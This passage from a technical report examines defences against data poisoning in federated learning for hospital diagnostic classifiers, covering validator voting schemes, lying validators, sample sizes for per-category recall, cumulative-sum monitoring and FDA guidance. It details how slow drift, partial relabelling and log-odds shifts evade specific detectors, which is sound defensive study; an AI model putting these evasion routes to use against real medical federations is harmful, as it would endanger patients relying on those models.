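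However, the result doesn't show which client caused the failure. If recall for collapsed lung drops from 85% to 45%, the server can reject the candidate and keep the previous model, but it then discards nineteen honest updates along with the false one, and the malicious hospital takes part again in the next round. Kabir, Song and colleagues (2023), in *FLShield*, point out that an attacker could halt training by making every candidate fail this way.

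### Who holds the test data

The server is the simplest choice to run the test. It can use the same cases in every round, which makes the counts comparable, and no one has to vote. But in a hospital federation, the records that would form such a set can't leave the institutions, as Abed, Mahmood and Chowdhury (2026) note in *PoCQ*. Ghaleb, Obeed and colleagues (2025), in *Federated Testing (FedTest)*, add that a server with data on every category would do better to train on them. Keeping the set representative is difficult when new hospitals join or the patients change, as Choi, Rachuri and colleagues (2025) argue in *SLVR*. *Data-Efficient Unlearning-Based Backdoor Detection in Federated Learning* (2026) also warns that scarce reference data can weaken a defence in which the server probes each client's model with clean labelled cases.

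Together, the clients hold more labelled cases, and far more varied ones, than a server could collect. The attacker doesn't know these data, so it can't easily prepare a model that passes the test on them. But the server has to trust the results the clients report. A malicious client can lie about its result, and an honest one with no cases of a disease can't judge how well the model recognises it.

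An outside body could hold a test set that no client sees, but someone would have to collect, label and update it. Alternatively, outside computers could test the model on the clients' encrypted data, as SLVR does.

### One round of BaFFLe

The best-known test by clients is BaFFLe, short for "backdoor detection via feedback-based federated learning". Andreina, Marson and colleagues (2020), in *BaFFLe*, add a vote to each round of training:

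1. The server averages the updates into a candidate model and picks ten clients at random as validators.
2. It sends them the candidate and the last $\ell+1$ models that the federation accepted.
3. Each validator runs all these models on its own labelled data and calculates how the errors in each category changed from one model to the next.
4. It compares the latest change with the earlier ones and votes to accept or reject the candidate.
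5. If at least $q$ validators vote to reject, the server discards the candidate and keeps the previous model.

The validators count two kinds of error. For a model $f$, a validator's data $D$ and a category $y$, let $M_y(f)$ be the share of all images in $D$ that belong to $y$ but receive another label. These are the missed cases. Let $F_y(f)$ be the share that belong elsewhere but receive the label $y$, the false assignments. The change from an accepted model $f$ to its successor $f'$ is a list of two numbers per category:

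$$v = \big(M_y(f)-M_y(f'),\; F_y(f)-F_y(f')\big)\quad\text{for every category } y$$

Suppose a hospital validates with 2,000 X-rays, of which 20 show a collapsed lung. The previous model missed 3 of them. The candidate misses 11 and labels the additional eight "normal". Missed collapsed lungs rise from 0.15% to 0.55% of all images, so their entry in $v$ is −0.40 percentage points. The entry for images falsely labeled normal is also −0.40. With ten findings, $v$ has eighteen other entries, which reflect ordinary fluctuation.

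The validator then calculates a local outlier factor, a measure of how isolated a point is compared with its neighbours. In simplified form,

$$\text{score}(v) \approx \frac{\text{average distance from } v \text{ to its } k \text{ nearest earlier changes}}{\text{average distance from those changes to their own neighbours}}$$

A score near 1 means the latest change is about as unusual as the earlier ones. Andreina and colleagues set $k$ to half of $\ell$. A validator votes to reject if the score exceeds the average score of the most recent accepted rounds (the last five when $\ell$ is 20).

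In the example, the two affected entries move $v$ by √(0.4² + 0.4²) = 0.57 points. If earlier changes typically lay 0.1 points apart, the score would be almost 6. If they lay a full point apart, it would be about 1.15, which is hard to distinguish from a clean round. The test counts errors per category but expresses them as shares of all images, so errors on a rare disease have little effect, as they do in overall accuracy. The score then combines all twenty entries, so fluctuation in the common findings can hide a failure in a rare one. Counting only 20 cases also adds chance error.

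### Ten validators, two of them lying

Malicious validators can vote to accept a poisoned candidate, or vote to reject clean ones and block training. Honest validators make mistakes as well. Suppose $m$ of $n$ validators lie, a share $\alpha$ of the honest ones wrongly reject a clean candidate, and a share $\beta$ wrongly accept a poisoned one. The quorum $q$ must be higher than the number of votes that a clean candidate can get against it, and no higher than the number that a poisoned one is sure to get:

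$$m + \alpha(n-m) \;<\; q \;\le\; (1-\beta)(n-m)$$

Andreina and colleagues first derive this condition with equal error rates, $\alpha=\beta$. Later, when they estimate how many lying validators BaFFLe can tolerate, they count only the honest validators who miss an attack.

Suppose two of ten validators lie, and of the eight honest ones, one rejects a clean candidate and two accept a poisoned one. The condition becomes 3 < $q$ ≤ 6, so a quorum of four, five or six works.

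| Candidate | Honest votes to reject | Lying votes to reject | Total | Result with a quorum of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 6 of 8 | 0 of 2 | 6 | Rejected |
| Clean | 1 of 8 | 2 of 2 | 3 | Accepted |

With a quorum of three, the two liars and one mistaken hospital could block clean rounds. With a quorum of seven, the poisoned candidate would pass. If a subtler attack gets past half of the honest validators, only four vote against the candidate, so the quorum has to be exactly four. If two honest validators also mistakenly reject clean candidates, the condition becomes 4 < $q$ ≤ 4, which no quorum can satisfy.

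The condition is hardest to meet for a rare disease. If twenty hospitals vote and only three treat a certain tumour, only those three can notice that the model no longer recognises it, so the quorum can't exceed three. But if each honest hospital wrongly rejected 15% of clean candidates, a clean candidate would draw about three votes against it on average. The server could count only the votes of hospitals that have cases of the disease, but then one malicious hospital among the three would hold a third of the votes.

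### What BaFFLe detected

Andreina and colleagues tested BaFFLe on CIFAR-10 with 100 clients and on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, with 3,550. The data were uneven, and ten clients trained in each round. A single attacker used model replacement. On CIFAR-10, its update made the model label cars in front of striped backgrounds as birds. No validator had pictures of such cars, so the validators could detect the attack only through its side effects on other images. On FEMNIST, the attacker relabelled a whole category.

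The table shows the results when only the clients vote and the quorum is five. The ranges cover three ways of dividing the data between the clients and the server.

| History $\ell$ | CIFAR-10: attacks missed | CIFAR-10: clean rounds rejected | FEMNIST: attacks missed | FEMNIST: clean rounds rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds | 0–10% | 1–2% | 100% | 0% |
| 20 rounds | 0% | 2–3% | 0% | 0% |
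| 30 rounds | 20–60% | 0–2% | 0–10% | 0% |

With a history of 20 rounds, the clients missed no attack on either dataset. On CIFAR-10, a server testing alone with its own share of the data also missed none, but it rejected 11% to 19% of the clean rounds. Voting reduces such false alarms because several validators have to make the same mistake. If ten validators each rejected 15% of clean rounds independently, five or more would reject the same clean round only 1% of the time. The measured false-alarm rate with voting is higher, at 2% to 3%, perhaps because some clean rounds look unusual to many validators.

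The length of the history strongly affects detection. With ten rounds, every version of the test missed every attack on FEMNIST, even when the server and clients voted together. With thirty, client voting on CIFAR-10 became unreliable. Andreina and colleagues suspect that a long history contains many small outliers, which make a new one look less unusual. They chose 20 rounds as the best balance between missed attacks and false alarms. A federation that has never been able to observe an attack can't choose the length this way or tell that its history is too short.

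The perfect scores are also based on few attacks, since each miss rate comes from five runs with at most three attacks each. Even detecting all fifteen attacks would be consistent with a true miss rate of up to about 18%.

Andreina and colleagues also tested attackers who knew the method and its settings and tuned their updates to pass its checks on the attackers' own data. The clients and the server voting together missed none of these attacks. The clients alone missed 11% under one of the three divisions of the data and none under the other two, while the server alone missed a third under two of the divisions. The defense thus seems to have benefited from the attackers not knowing the clients' data, although each rate appears to come from only about nine attacks.

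In the worst case, five of the ten validators misjudged such an attack. The experiments had no lying validators, so the other five votes would have been enough to reject it. If two of the ten had lied and half of the honest ones had made the same mistake, only four votes to reject would have remained, one short of the quorum.

### Attacks without a sudden change

In the main experiments, the model had already trained for 10,000 clean rounds and was more than 90% accurate. Each attack was a single scaled update that changed the model abruptly. These conditions favour detection because BaFFLe compares each round's change with the changes in earlier rounds.

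A hospital employee who relabels images before training begins causes no such jump. The hospital sends a slightly corrupted update in every round, and recall for collapsed lung never rises as high as it should. The accepted models that BaFFLe uses as its reference are then harmed in the same way, and a slow drift can stay within their normal variation. BaFFLe would probably miss this attack even if every validator were honest and had plenty of cases.

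In one of the original experiments, the attacker did poison the model early, injecting false updates at rounds 100 and 300, before the federation switched BaFFLe on at round 530. On CIFAR-10, the effects of these early injections faded within about a round, and BaFFLe later missed only one injection, on FEMNIST. But these were again isolated attacks with honest training in between. Andreina and colleagues also warn that BaFFLe can mistake rapid honest progress early in training for poisoning, which delays the model.

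Other researchers got much worse results with BaFFLe. In *CrowdGuard*, Rieger, Krauß and colleagues (2022) ran it on a less mature CIFAR-10 model after 30 clean warm-up rounds, and the attack still succeeded 80% of the time. In *Runtime Backdoor Detection for Federated Learning via Representational Dissimilarity Analysis* (2025), attackers poisoned continuously and BaFFLe began after ten rounds. It lowered the attack success rate by about 25% on average but left it above 45%. The short history may explain part of this, since ten rounds were also too few on FEMNIST. Both papers present competing defences, so the researchers had less reason to tune BaFFLe carefully.

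Rieger and colleagues object that a careful attacker can keep the model's answers on ordinary images unchanged. This is a serious weakness of category-by-category testing against trigger backdoors, but it matters much less when the model fails on a whole disease.

### Testing the updates behind the model

In some designs, clients test individual contributions so that the server can remove a harmful one and keep the rest. The server again has to identify which client caused the failure, but it uses measurements of the model's answers instead of distances between parameters.

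In Kabir and colleagues' FLShield, the server doesn't send out single updates, because a malicious validator could use them to reconstruct another client's training data. It groups similar updates and averages each group, or mixes each update with others like it. Validators then measure how each resulting model $E$ changes the loss in each category, compared with the previous shared model $G_{t-1}$:

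$$I_y(E) = \frac{1}{|D_y|}\sum_{x\in D_y}\big(L(G_{t-1},x)-L(E,x)\big)$$

Here $D_y$ contains only the validator's images of category $y$, so a rare disease counts as much as a common one. The server removes unusual reports and averages the rest. It then scores each model by its lowest $I_y$, which belongs to the category that the model harms most, and keeps the better half.

The table shows results from tests in which 40% of the clients relabelled one category. The last row shows the result when the server knows which updates are malicious and removes them all. The FLShield row is for its grouped version.

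| Rule | Fashion-MNIST: recall | Fashion-MNIST: overall accuracy | CIFAR-10: recall | CIFAR-10: overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 36.9% | 82.9% | 50.7% | 76.2% |
| FLAME | 42.0% | 81.6% | 48.9% | 72.9% |
| FLTrust | 59.7% | 84.0% | 57.2% | 73.8% |
| FLShield | 84.0% | 87.1% | 81.1% | 79.0% |
| Perfect removal | 82.0% | 87.8% | 83.6% | 78.8% |

FLShield brought recall close to the level of perfect removal, while the two rules that compare updates left it far lower. Kabir and colleagues also let malicious validators falsify their reports with full knowledge of the defence, but these attacks had little success. The clearest effect was on the grouped version, whose rates of recognising malicious and honest updates fell by 10% under a trigger backdoor.

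FLShield would have two drawbacks for a hospital federation. It discards half of the models in every round, even when all clients are honest. Validators also leave a category blank if they have too few cases of it, and the server estimates the missing values from the other reports. If only three of twenty hospitals treat a tumour, seventeen of the twenty values could be estimates.

FedTest uses a simpler measure, overall accuracy. Some clients test the others' models and report the results, and the server weights each model by a score based on its accuracy raised to the fourth power. Ghaleb and colleagues tested it with 20 clients, three of which sent random parameters. FedTest resisted these better than plain averaging did, but random parameters are easy to recognise. A model that misses every collapsed lung but is otherwise normal has an accuracy of 89.15%, compared with 90% for the others,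 so its weight falls only from 5% to 4.8%.

### AntiFLipper and the single accuracy figure

In AntiFLipper, whose comparison of defences appeared above, each client tests the shared model on its own training data and reports one number, the overall accuracy $A_j$. The test is really of the client's labels. If most clients are honest, the model disagrees with false labels, and the client that holds them reports a low accuracy. The server compares each report with the mean $\bar{A}$ and adjusts the client's trust score:

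$$T_j \leftarrow T_j \pm \eta\,(\bar{A}-A_j)^2$$

The sign is minus for clients below the mean and plus for the others. With $N$ clients, each client's trust score starts at $1/N$. The server rescales the scores to add up to one and uses them as weights in the average. Rahman and colleagues set $\eta$ to 0.1. The server permanently excludes any client whose trust score falls below 0.0005 in six rounds.

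With 40% of clients malicious, AntiFLipper identified all of them and excluded no honest client. On CIFAR-10 this took 15 rounds with even data and 18 with uneven data. Its overall accuracy, averaged over all rounds, was 70.1% on even data, about the same as LFighter's, and 68.2% on uneven data, the highest of the defences compared.

But these attackers relabelled every image they had. A model with 70% accuracy scores close to zero on labels that are all wrong, so the client loses its initial trust within a few rounds. The hospital that relabels only its collapsed-lung images falsifies 1% of its labels. Its reported accuracy drops by at most 0.85 points, to about 0.81 points below the mean of twenty hospitals. The penalty is 0.1 × 0.0081² ≈ 0.0000065 per round. Starting from a trust of 0.05, the hospital would take about 7,600 rounds to fall to the threshold.

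An honest hospital whose accuracy is 5 points below the mean because its cases are difficult would reach the threshold after about 200 rounds, so AntiFLipper would exclude it long before the malicious one. Rahman and colleagues acknowledge that partial relabelling may escape detection and that the method can't distinguish poisoning from persistent differences in data. Measuring accuracy separately for each category would make the false labels much easier to detect, but it would also reveal more about each hospital's patients.

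### When clients misreport their scores

Every design in which clients report results has to deal with false reports. Rahman and colleagues say that AntiFLipper can't detect a client that reports a made-up accuracy near the mean. They assume that protected software does the testing, for example in a trusted execution environment, a secure area of a processor that can prove which code it runs. Rieger and colleagues use the same hardware in CrowdGuard but explain that it isn't enough, because the client still chooses the data that the code receives. The hardware keeps the models confidential but doesn't ensure that clients vote honestly.

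CrowdGuard therefore looks for dishonest votes by comparing how clients vote. Each client judges every other client's model, and the server splits the resulting lists of votes into two groups by similarity, keeps the larger group and adopts its most common list. This is safer than a plain majority, in which 49 malicious validators out of 100 would need only one honest validator's mistake to save a poisoned update. In tests on CIFAR-10 and handwritten digits, with up to 49% of clients malicious, CrowdGuard found every poisoned update and rejected no honest one, except in the first round of an untrained model, when it accepted everything. Its validators compare activations in all layers of the network rather than final answers, which may explain why it worked even when no two clients held the same category.

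A client can also lie to harm a competitor. *Private and Robust Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning* (2026) finds that in schemes that score each client's contribution, a client can lower the others' scores by reporting deflated values. It suggests anomaly detection, or using a median instead of the sum.

SLVR removes the reports. Each client splits part of its training data into secret shares and gives one to each of several computing parties. The shares are random-looking numbers that reveal the original data only when added together. The parties jointly calculate how much a client's model improves accuracy on another client's data, and no single party sees the data or the result. If $m$ clients are malicious, a committee of $2m+1$ clients supplies the test data for each model, so most of the committee is honest. The parties drop the $m/2$ highest and $m/2$ lowest scores and average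 the rest.

Malicious clients can still supply false test data, so Choi and colleagues tested the worst case by letting them set their scores directly. With 10 of 100 clients malicious, CIFAR-10 accuracy after 500 rounds was still 73%, while four rules based on the length or direction of updates ended between 12% and 29% under attacks tailored to each. Averaging the scores is less safe in a small federation. With two malicious hospitals among twenty, the committee has five members, and the parties drop the highest and lowest scores. If both malicious hospitals are on the committee, which happens in about 5% of random draws, one false score remains among the three that are averaged, but using the median instead would exclude it.

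SLVR's standard score is also the change in overall accuracy, and the attacks in these tests targeted the whole model. A hospital that lowers the model's accuracy on only one rare disease would probably pass the check. The framework allows other scores, so a federation could score accuracy in each category instead, provided the committee has enough cases of each.

In *Defending Against Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning with Blockchain* (2023), randomly chosen clients test the combined model on private data and then vote on it. Because the data are secret, the test is difficult to prepare for, but other members can't repeat it. Abed and colleagues regard this as a basic flaw of such votes, since a liar can always claim that its data are different. In their PoCQ, validators publish the numbers behind each vote, so any member can recalculate them and expose a false one. PoCQ permanently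 removes a member only for provable misconduct. If the evidence is only statistical and the member may be honest, PoCQ suspends it for a limited time.

However, the published numbers describe the lengths and directions of updates, not the model's errors on patients, so PoCQ loses the main advantage of testing the model's answers. Abed and colleagues mention a design that keeps this advantage, in which every member tests on the same public dataset and can repeat everyone else's results. Hospitals would first need to assemble such a dataset, and the attacker would have a copy too.

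## Which measure to use and how many cases it needs

A per-category test produces a count, such as 41 of 50 collapsed lungs recognised. An unchanged model would get a slightly different count on another 50 images, so the tester has to decide how large a fall is too large to be chance. That threshold depends on the measure, the number of cases and the number of tests.

### Chance error in the twenty-hospital test

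A proportion $p$ measured on $n$ cases typically misses the true value by about one standard error:

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

*Extended sample size calculations for evaluation of prediction models using a threshold* (Whittle, Ensor and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula for both overall accuracy and sensitivity, the medical name for recall. In the hospital example, $n$ is 5,000 for accuracy, since every test image counts, but only 50 for collapsed lung recall, since only 50 images show one.

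| Measure | Cases | Value before the attack | Standard error | Fall | Fall in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 5,000 | 90% | 0.42 points | 0.4 points | 0.9 |
| Recall for collapsed lung | 50 | 85% | 5.05 points | 40 points | 7.9 |

Overall accuracy has a standard error twelve times smaller than that of recall on the targeted category, but the attack lowers it a hundred times less. Accuracy therefore falls by about one standard error, which is within ordinary chance, while recall falls by about eight, which is practically impossible without a real change. More test images would shrink both standard errors by the same factor, so recall would always show the attack more clearly. The server would need about 350,000 images for overall accuracy to show the attack as clearly as recall does with 5,000.

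Precision (the share of the model's "collapsed lung" answers that are right) and the F1 score are less suitable because both depend on how common the disease is in the test set. Whittle and colleagues note that sensitivity is relatively unaffected by how common the disease is. If new hospitals joined and changed the mix of test cases, F1 could fall even if the model stayed the same.

### How many cases reveal a ten-point fall

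Few attacks would be crude enough to cut recall by 40 points. Suppose recall for collapsed lung drops from 85% to 75%, so the model misses 500 of the 2,000 cases a year instead of 300. With 50 test cases, that 10-point drop is only two standard errors.

The server raises an alarm when measured recall falls below a cutoff. It sets the cutoff $z_\alpha$ standard errors below the normal recall $R_0$, where $z_\alpha$ determines how often an unharmed model causes a false alarm. The test's power is the chance that it detects a real fall to $R_1$. For a given power, $R_1$ has to lie $z_\beta$ of its own standard errors below the cutoff:

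$$R_0 - z_\alpha\sqrt{\frac{R_0(1-R_0)}{n}} = R_1 + z_\beta\sqrt{\frac{R_1(1-R_1)}{n}}$$

Solving for $n$ gives

$$n = \left(\frac{z_\alpha\sqrt{R_0(1-R_0)} + z_\beta\sqrt{R_1(1-R_1)}}{R_0-R_1}\right)^2$$

For a false-alarm rate of 5%, $z_\alpha$ is 1.645, and for a power of 80%, $z_\beta$ is 0.842. The fraction is (1.645 × 0.357 + 0.842 × 0.433)/0.10 = 9.52, and its square is 90.6, so the server needs 91 cases of collapsed lung.

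A federation will rarely run just one test. Checking ten findings in each of 200 rounds takes 2,000 tests, and with a 5% false-alarm rate per test, about 100 of them would raise false alarms when there is no attacker. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across all the tests at or below 5%.

| Tests | False-alarm rate per test | $z_\alpha$ | Cases needed | Images at 1% prevalence | Images at 0.1% prevalence |
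|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1.645 | 91 | 9,100 | 91,000 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 2.576 | 165 | 16,500 | 165,000 |
| 2,000 | 0.0025% | 4.056 | 329 | 32,900 | 329,000 |

Making each test 2,000 times stricter requires less than four times as many cases, because large chance errors are very rare. But even the first row requires more cases than the federation's 5,000 images can supply. With 50 collapsed lungs, a single test has a power of about 60%, which falls to about 4% after correction for 2,000 tests. The correction is also stricter than necessary, since the models of neighbouring rounds are nearly the same and their false alarms tend to coincide.

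These figures rest on a normal approximation, which Whittle and colleagues call unreliable for small samples and for proportions near 0 or 1. They also assume a false-alarm rate that regulators may consider high. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), a draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, gives 2.5% as the usual rate for a one-sided test, which raises the number of cases needed from 91 to 114.

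Work on clinical validation arrives at similar numbers based on how precisely a study should estimate recall. Whittle and colleagues suggest a 95% confidence interval no wider than 10 points. At a recall of 85%, this takes 196 cases, or about 19,600 images at 1% prevalence. *An Elaboration on Sample Size Planning* (2023) tabulates the total number of patients needed at a recall of 50%, where the interval is widest. A study needs 804 patients if half of them have the disease and 8,040 if 5% do. *External validation of clinical prediction models* (2021) cites a rule of thumb of at least 100 patients with the outcome, and preferably more than 250 to detect small but important changes. Many published studies fall short, and Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024) warn in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)* that small samples have led to misleading claims about models' reliability.

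### Scoring the same cases with both models

The server can manage with fewer cases if it runs the old and the new model on the same images. An image too blurred for either model counts against both and drops out of the comparison. Only the images on which the models disagree matter. If the old model alone is right on a share $b$ of the cases and the new model alone on a share $c$, the fall in recall is $b-c$, with a standard error of

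$$\sqrt{\frac{b+c-(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

Suppose only the old model catches 12% of the collapsed lungs and only the new model catches another 2%. One test of both models on the same images then needs 85 cases. If those shares are 10% and zero, it needs 60. Testing the models on separate sets of images would take about 197 cases for each. The figure of 91 assumed that the server knew the old model's recall exactly. Using the same images does not reduce the number of cases if the two models make unrelated errors, but models from nearby rounds rarely do.

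If there is no real change, a case on which the models disagree is equally likely to be a gain or a loss. The probability of five losses and no gains is then 1/2⁵, or about 3%, which is low enough for one test at the 5% level. The strictest row of the table requires 16 losses and no gains. The original attack produces 20 losses among the 50 collapsed-lung cases, so even a small test set is enough to detect it clearly.

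FDA also wants device makers to test a diagnostic device and its comparator on the same patients, because one group of patients may be harder to diagnose than another. In its draft, FDA says that test data should stay out of development. If the server uses a set of images in every round to decide whether to accept a model, those images are part of development, so the federation needs another set for the final evaluation.

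### Risk scores that keep their ranking

Some models output a probability instead of a finding, and doctors act when that probability exceeds a threshold. Three measures are common for such models.

The AUC, the area under the ROC curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the disease gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. Calibration is how closely predicted risk matches observed risk. If a model is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients given a risk of 20% should develop the disease. Sensitivity at a fixed threshold is the share of patients with the disease whose predicted risk is above the threshold.

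An attack can roughly halve the predicted risks without changing the AUC. A risk $p$ has log-odds of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. In a softmax classifier, lowering the disease's constant $b_i$ by 0.7 lowers every patient's log-odds by 0.7. For a patient with a 20% risk, the log-odds fall from −1.39 to −2.09, which corresponds to a risk of 11%. Since all the log-odds fall by the same amount, the ranking of patients stays the same, and the AUC depends only on that ranking.

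The table shows 1,000 patients whose risk of stroke the model predicted correctly before the attack.

| Patients | True risk | Strokes | Predicted risk before | Predicted risk after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 5% | 20 | 5% | 2.5% |
| 300 | 10% | 30 | 10% | 5.2% |
| 200 | 20% | 40 | 20% | 11.0% |
| 100 | 40% | 40 | 40% | 24.9% |

The model now predicts 73 strokes, but 130 occur. If doctors offer preventive treatment to patients whose predicted risk is above 15%, they no longer offer it to the third group, in which 40 people will have a stroke.

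| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Calibration slope | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Observed strokes divided by expected strokes | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 15% | 62% | 31% |
| Sensitivity at a threshold of 22% | 31% | 31% |

The ratio of observed to expected strokes detects the attack, but the AUC and the calibration slope miss it because the attack shifts all the predicted log-odds equally. The calibration slope measures only whether those log-odds are too spread out or too bunched together. Sensitivity detects the attack only if the shift moves patients across the chosen threshold, which is a reason to check a range of thresholds, as Whittle and colleagues advise. Villegas-Ch's anomaly detector had the same problem without an attacker, with a high AUC but low recall.

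Riley and colleagues say that validation studies often neglect calibration. Measuring it fully takes many patients. For a model that predicts whether hospital patients with covid-19 will deteriorate, they calculate a minimum of 949 patients, 408 of whom deteriorate. For failure of mechanical heart valves, which affects 1.8% of patients, *Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (2021) arrives at 9,835 patients and 177 failures. The calibration slope determines both totals, although it is the part of calibration that this attack leaves alone. The ratio of observed to expected cases needs fewer patients. Whittle and colleagues give the formula, with $\phi$ for the share of patients who develop the disease:

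$$N = \frac{1-\phi}{\phi\,SE^2}$$

Here $SE$ is the standard error of the logarithm of the ratio. Detecting a ratio of 1.8 with 80% power in one test requires a standard error of about 0.23, which the server can reach with only about 16 strokes among 123 patients.

A single hospital would struggle to cause a shift this large by relabelling. If it holds 5% of the strokes and relabels them all as non-strokes, a model that fits the pooled data perfectly predicts a risk of 19% instead of 20%. The ratio is only 1.05, and the server would need about 2,000 strokes to detect it. A specialist centre with 60% of the cases could lower the same predicted risk to 8%.

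Stroke records also arrive late, since a ten-year risk takes ten years to check. In the meantime, the server can compare how many strokes the old and new models predict for the same patients, here 130 and 73. This comparison requires no outcome records, but it doesn't show which model is right.

### A fall of one point per round

All these tests can miss a slow decline if the server compares each model only with the one before. Suppose recall for collapsed lung falls by one percentage point per round. On 50 cases, that is half a case, so consecutive models differ by at most one lost case, and no sensible test would raise an alarm. After 40 rounds, recall has fallen to 45%, as low as after the original attack. BaFFLe's window of 20 earlier changes has the same weakness.

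The remedy is to compare every round with a fixed reference and to add up the shortfalls, a method called the cumulative-sum test. Let $m_t$ be the number of cases missed in round $t$ out of $n$, $R_0$ the reference recall and $k$ an allowance for falls too small to matter. The server keeps a running total, starting at zero:

$$S_t = \max\big(0,\; S_{t-1} + m_t - n(1-R_0+k)\big)$$

It raises an alarm when $S_t$ reaches a limit $h$. The total $S_t$ rises when more cases are missed than the reference and the allowance permit, and falls when fewer are missed. $S_t$ never goes below zero, because a negative total built up over a long good period would hide a later decline.

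With 50 fresh cases per round, a reference recall of 85% and an allowance of 5 points, the server tolerates 50 × 0.20 = 10 missed cases per round. In the table, true recall starts at 85% and falls one point per round. In the first four rounds the model misses 9, 7, 10 and 8 cases, never more than 10, so the total stays at zero.

| Round | True recall | Missed cases | Change from the previous round | Missed cases minus 10 | Running total |
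|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 11 | +3 | +1 | 1 |
| 6 | 79% | 10 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 78% | 9 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 8 | 77% | 13 | +4 | +3 | 3 |
| 9 | 76% | 12 | −1 | +2 | 5 |
| 10 | 75% | 14 | +2 | +4 | 9 |
| 11 | 74% | 13 | −1 | +3 | 12 |
| 12 | 73% | 14 | +1 | +4 | 16 |

With a limit of 14, the alarm comes in round 12. Changes from one round to the next never exceed four cases, about one standard error for the difference between two sets of 50, and are decreases as often as increases.

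The limit of 14 is about as strict as the correction for 2,000 tests. By a standard approximation, an unharmed model with a true recall of 85% reaches the limit about once in 38,000 rounds, so watching ten findings for 200 rounds carries about a 5% chance of a false alarm. A separate test of each round against the same 85% would need 20 missed cases out of 50 to be equally strict. The declining model doesn't average 20 misses until round 25, although random variation would usually trigger that alarm somewhat earlier.

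After a sudden fall from 85% to 75%, the model misses 12.5 cases and the total rises by 2.5 per round on average. The alarm comes after about six rounds, or about 300 cases. That is close to the 329 cases a single corrected test would need, but the federation collects its cases over time.

The test misses a fall of four points, which stays within the allowance and can last indefinitely. It also needs a sound reference, which a model poisoned from the first round can't provide. Clinicians can avoid this second problem by setting a minimum recall in advance.

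Few federations would have 50 new collapsed-lung cases for every training round. If the server reuses the same 50 and they happen to be harder than average, they would push the total up in every round. The reference should then be the number of those 50 that a trusted earlier model missed. The calculated false-alarm rate no longer applies, because the rounds are not independent.

### What regulators ask for

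Regulators have not yet settled how to test for a narrow failure of this kind. The FDA issued draft guidance in January 2025. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that finalising it is a top priority for fiscal year 2027, so it was still a draft in October 2026. The final version will not be binding. *FDA Requests Public Comment on How to Measure and Manage Performance*, from the law firm Fenwick, reports that the agency has also asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices.

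FDA's draft warns, by the same reasoning as the accuracy formula, that good results in some groups of patients can mask poor ones in others when a maker tests only the whole population. It recommends separate results by sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and equipment, among other factors. It also recommends that makers justify their sample size and decide before the study how they will correct for multiple tests. For risk scores, FDA lists the calibration plot alongside the ROC curve, and a maker that drew both would notice the halved stroke risks.

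The requirement for the number of patients is weaker. FDA asks for enough patients for adequate statistical power only in subgroups about which the maker makes a specific claim. For other subgroups, it asks for "reasonable numbers of patients". A maker that claims nothing specific about a rare form of a disease could therefore report recall for that form from a handful of cases, too few to reveal a ten-point fall.

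The burden of proof matters as much as the numbers. The alarms described above assume that the model is sound until the data show otherwise, so a small test set favours a poisoned model. Studies of diagnostic accuracy start from the opposite assumption. In *A Seamless Design for the Combination of a Case–Control and a Cohort* (2025), the hypothesis to refute is that sensitivity is no better than a predefined minimum:

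$$H_0: R \le R_{\min} \qquad \text{against} \qquad H_1: R > R_{\min}$$

*Gallium-68-labeled fibroblast activation protein inhibitor-46 PET* (2023), the protocol for a trial of a pancreatic cancer scan, uses such a test with a minimum sensitivity of 75%. The expected true sensitivity is 90%, which gives the test a power of 92.7% with 60 patients.

If the federation required proof that recall for collapsed lung exceeds 75%, a model with a true recall of 85% would need about 103 cases to pass 80% of the time. With 50 cases, it would fail about half the time. With ten or fewer, no model could pass, because a model with a true recall of only 75% would still get a perfect score on ten cases 5.6% of the time, more than the 5% the test allows. If the server applied this requirement in every round, it would reject far too many clean candidates. The requirement is sensible before deployment, because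 the federation would have to collect enough cases of each disease or say openly that it hasn't tested the model on them.

FDA recommends that makers monitor a device's performance after deployment. The draft lists causes of decline to watch for, such as changes in the patients, the input data or the data pipeline, but it doesn't specify a statistical test, so makers choose between single comparisons and a cumulative sum. FDA generally doesn't require a monitoring plan in the application for devices it clears because they resemble one already on the market.

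FDA also names data poisoning as a cybersecurity risk that could affect medical diagnosis. It suggests possible controls, including validating and cleaning the data, detecting anomalies and checking data integrity. In a federation, only the hospital that holds the records can do most of this. An integrity check such as a cryptographic hash would show whether the records changed after the hospital computed the hash, but not whether the labels were already false.

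## Harm to groups that the tested categories do not separate

Recall for collapsed lung averages over children and adults, portable and fixed X-ray machines, and typical and unusual presentations, so it can hide poor recall in one group just as overall accuracy can hide poor recall for one disease. If a group makes up a share $\rho$ of the cases in a category and only that group's recall changes, the category's recall changes by $\rho$ times that amount.

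Suppose that 5% of the collapsed lungs in the federation's data appear on images from portable bedside machines. An attack lowers recall for these images from 85% to 45% and changes nothing else.

| Measure | Before | After | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 90.00% | 89.98% | 0.02 points |
| Recall for collapsed lung | 85% | 83% | 2 points |
| Recall for collapsed lung, portable machines | 85% | 45% | 40 points |

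Of the 2,000 collapsed lungs in a year, 100 are imaged on portable machines, and the model now misses 55 of those instead of 15. By the sample-size calculation above, a server that measures only overall recall for collapsed lung needs about 2,040 cases to detect the two-point fall, which takes about 204,000 images to collect. A server that counts the portable cases separately needs only nine, but collecting nine takes about 18,000 images, and the federation's 5,000 test images contain two or three. Counting the portable cases separately also helps only if someone thought of portable machines beforehand.

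### Poisoning a subpopulation

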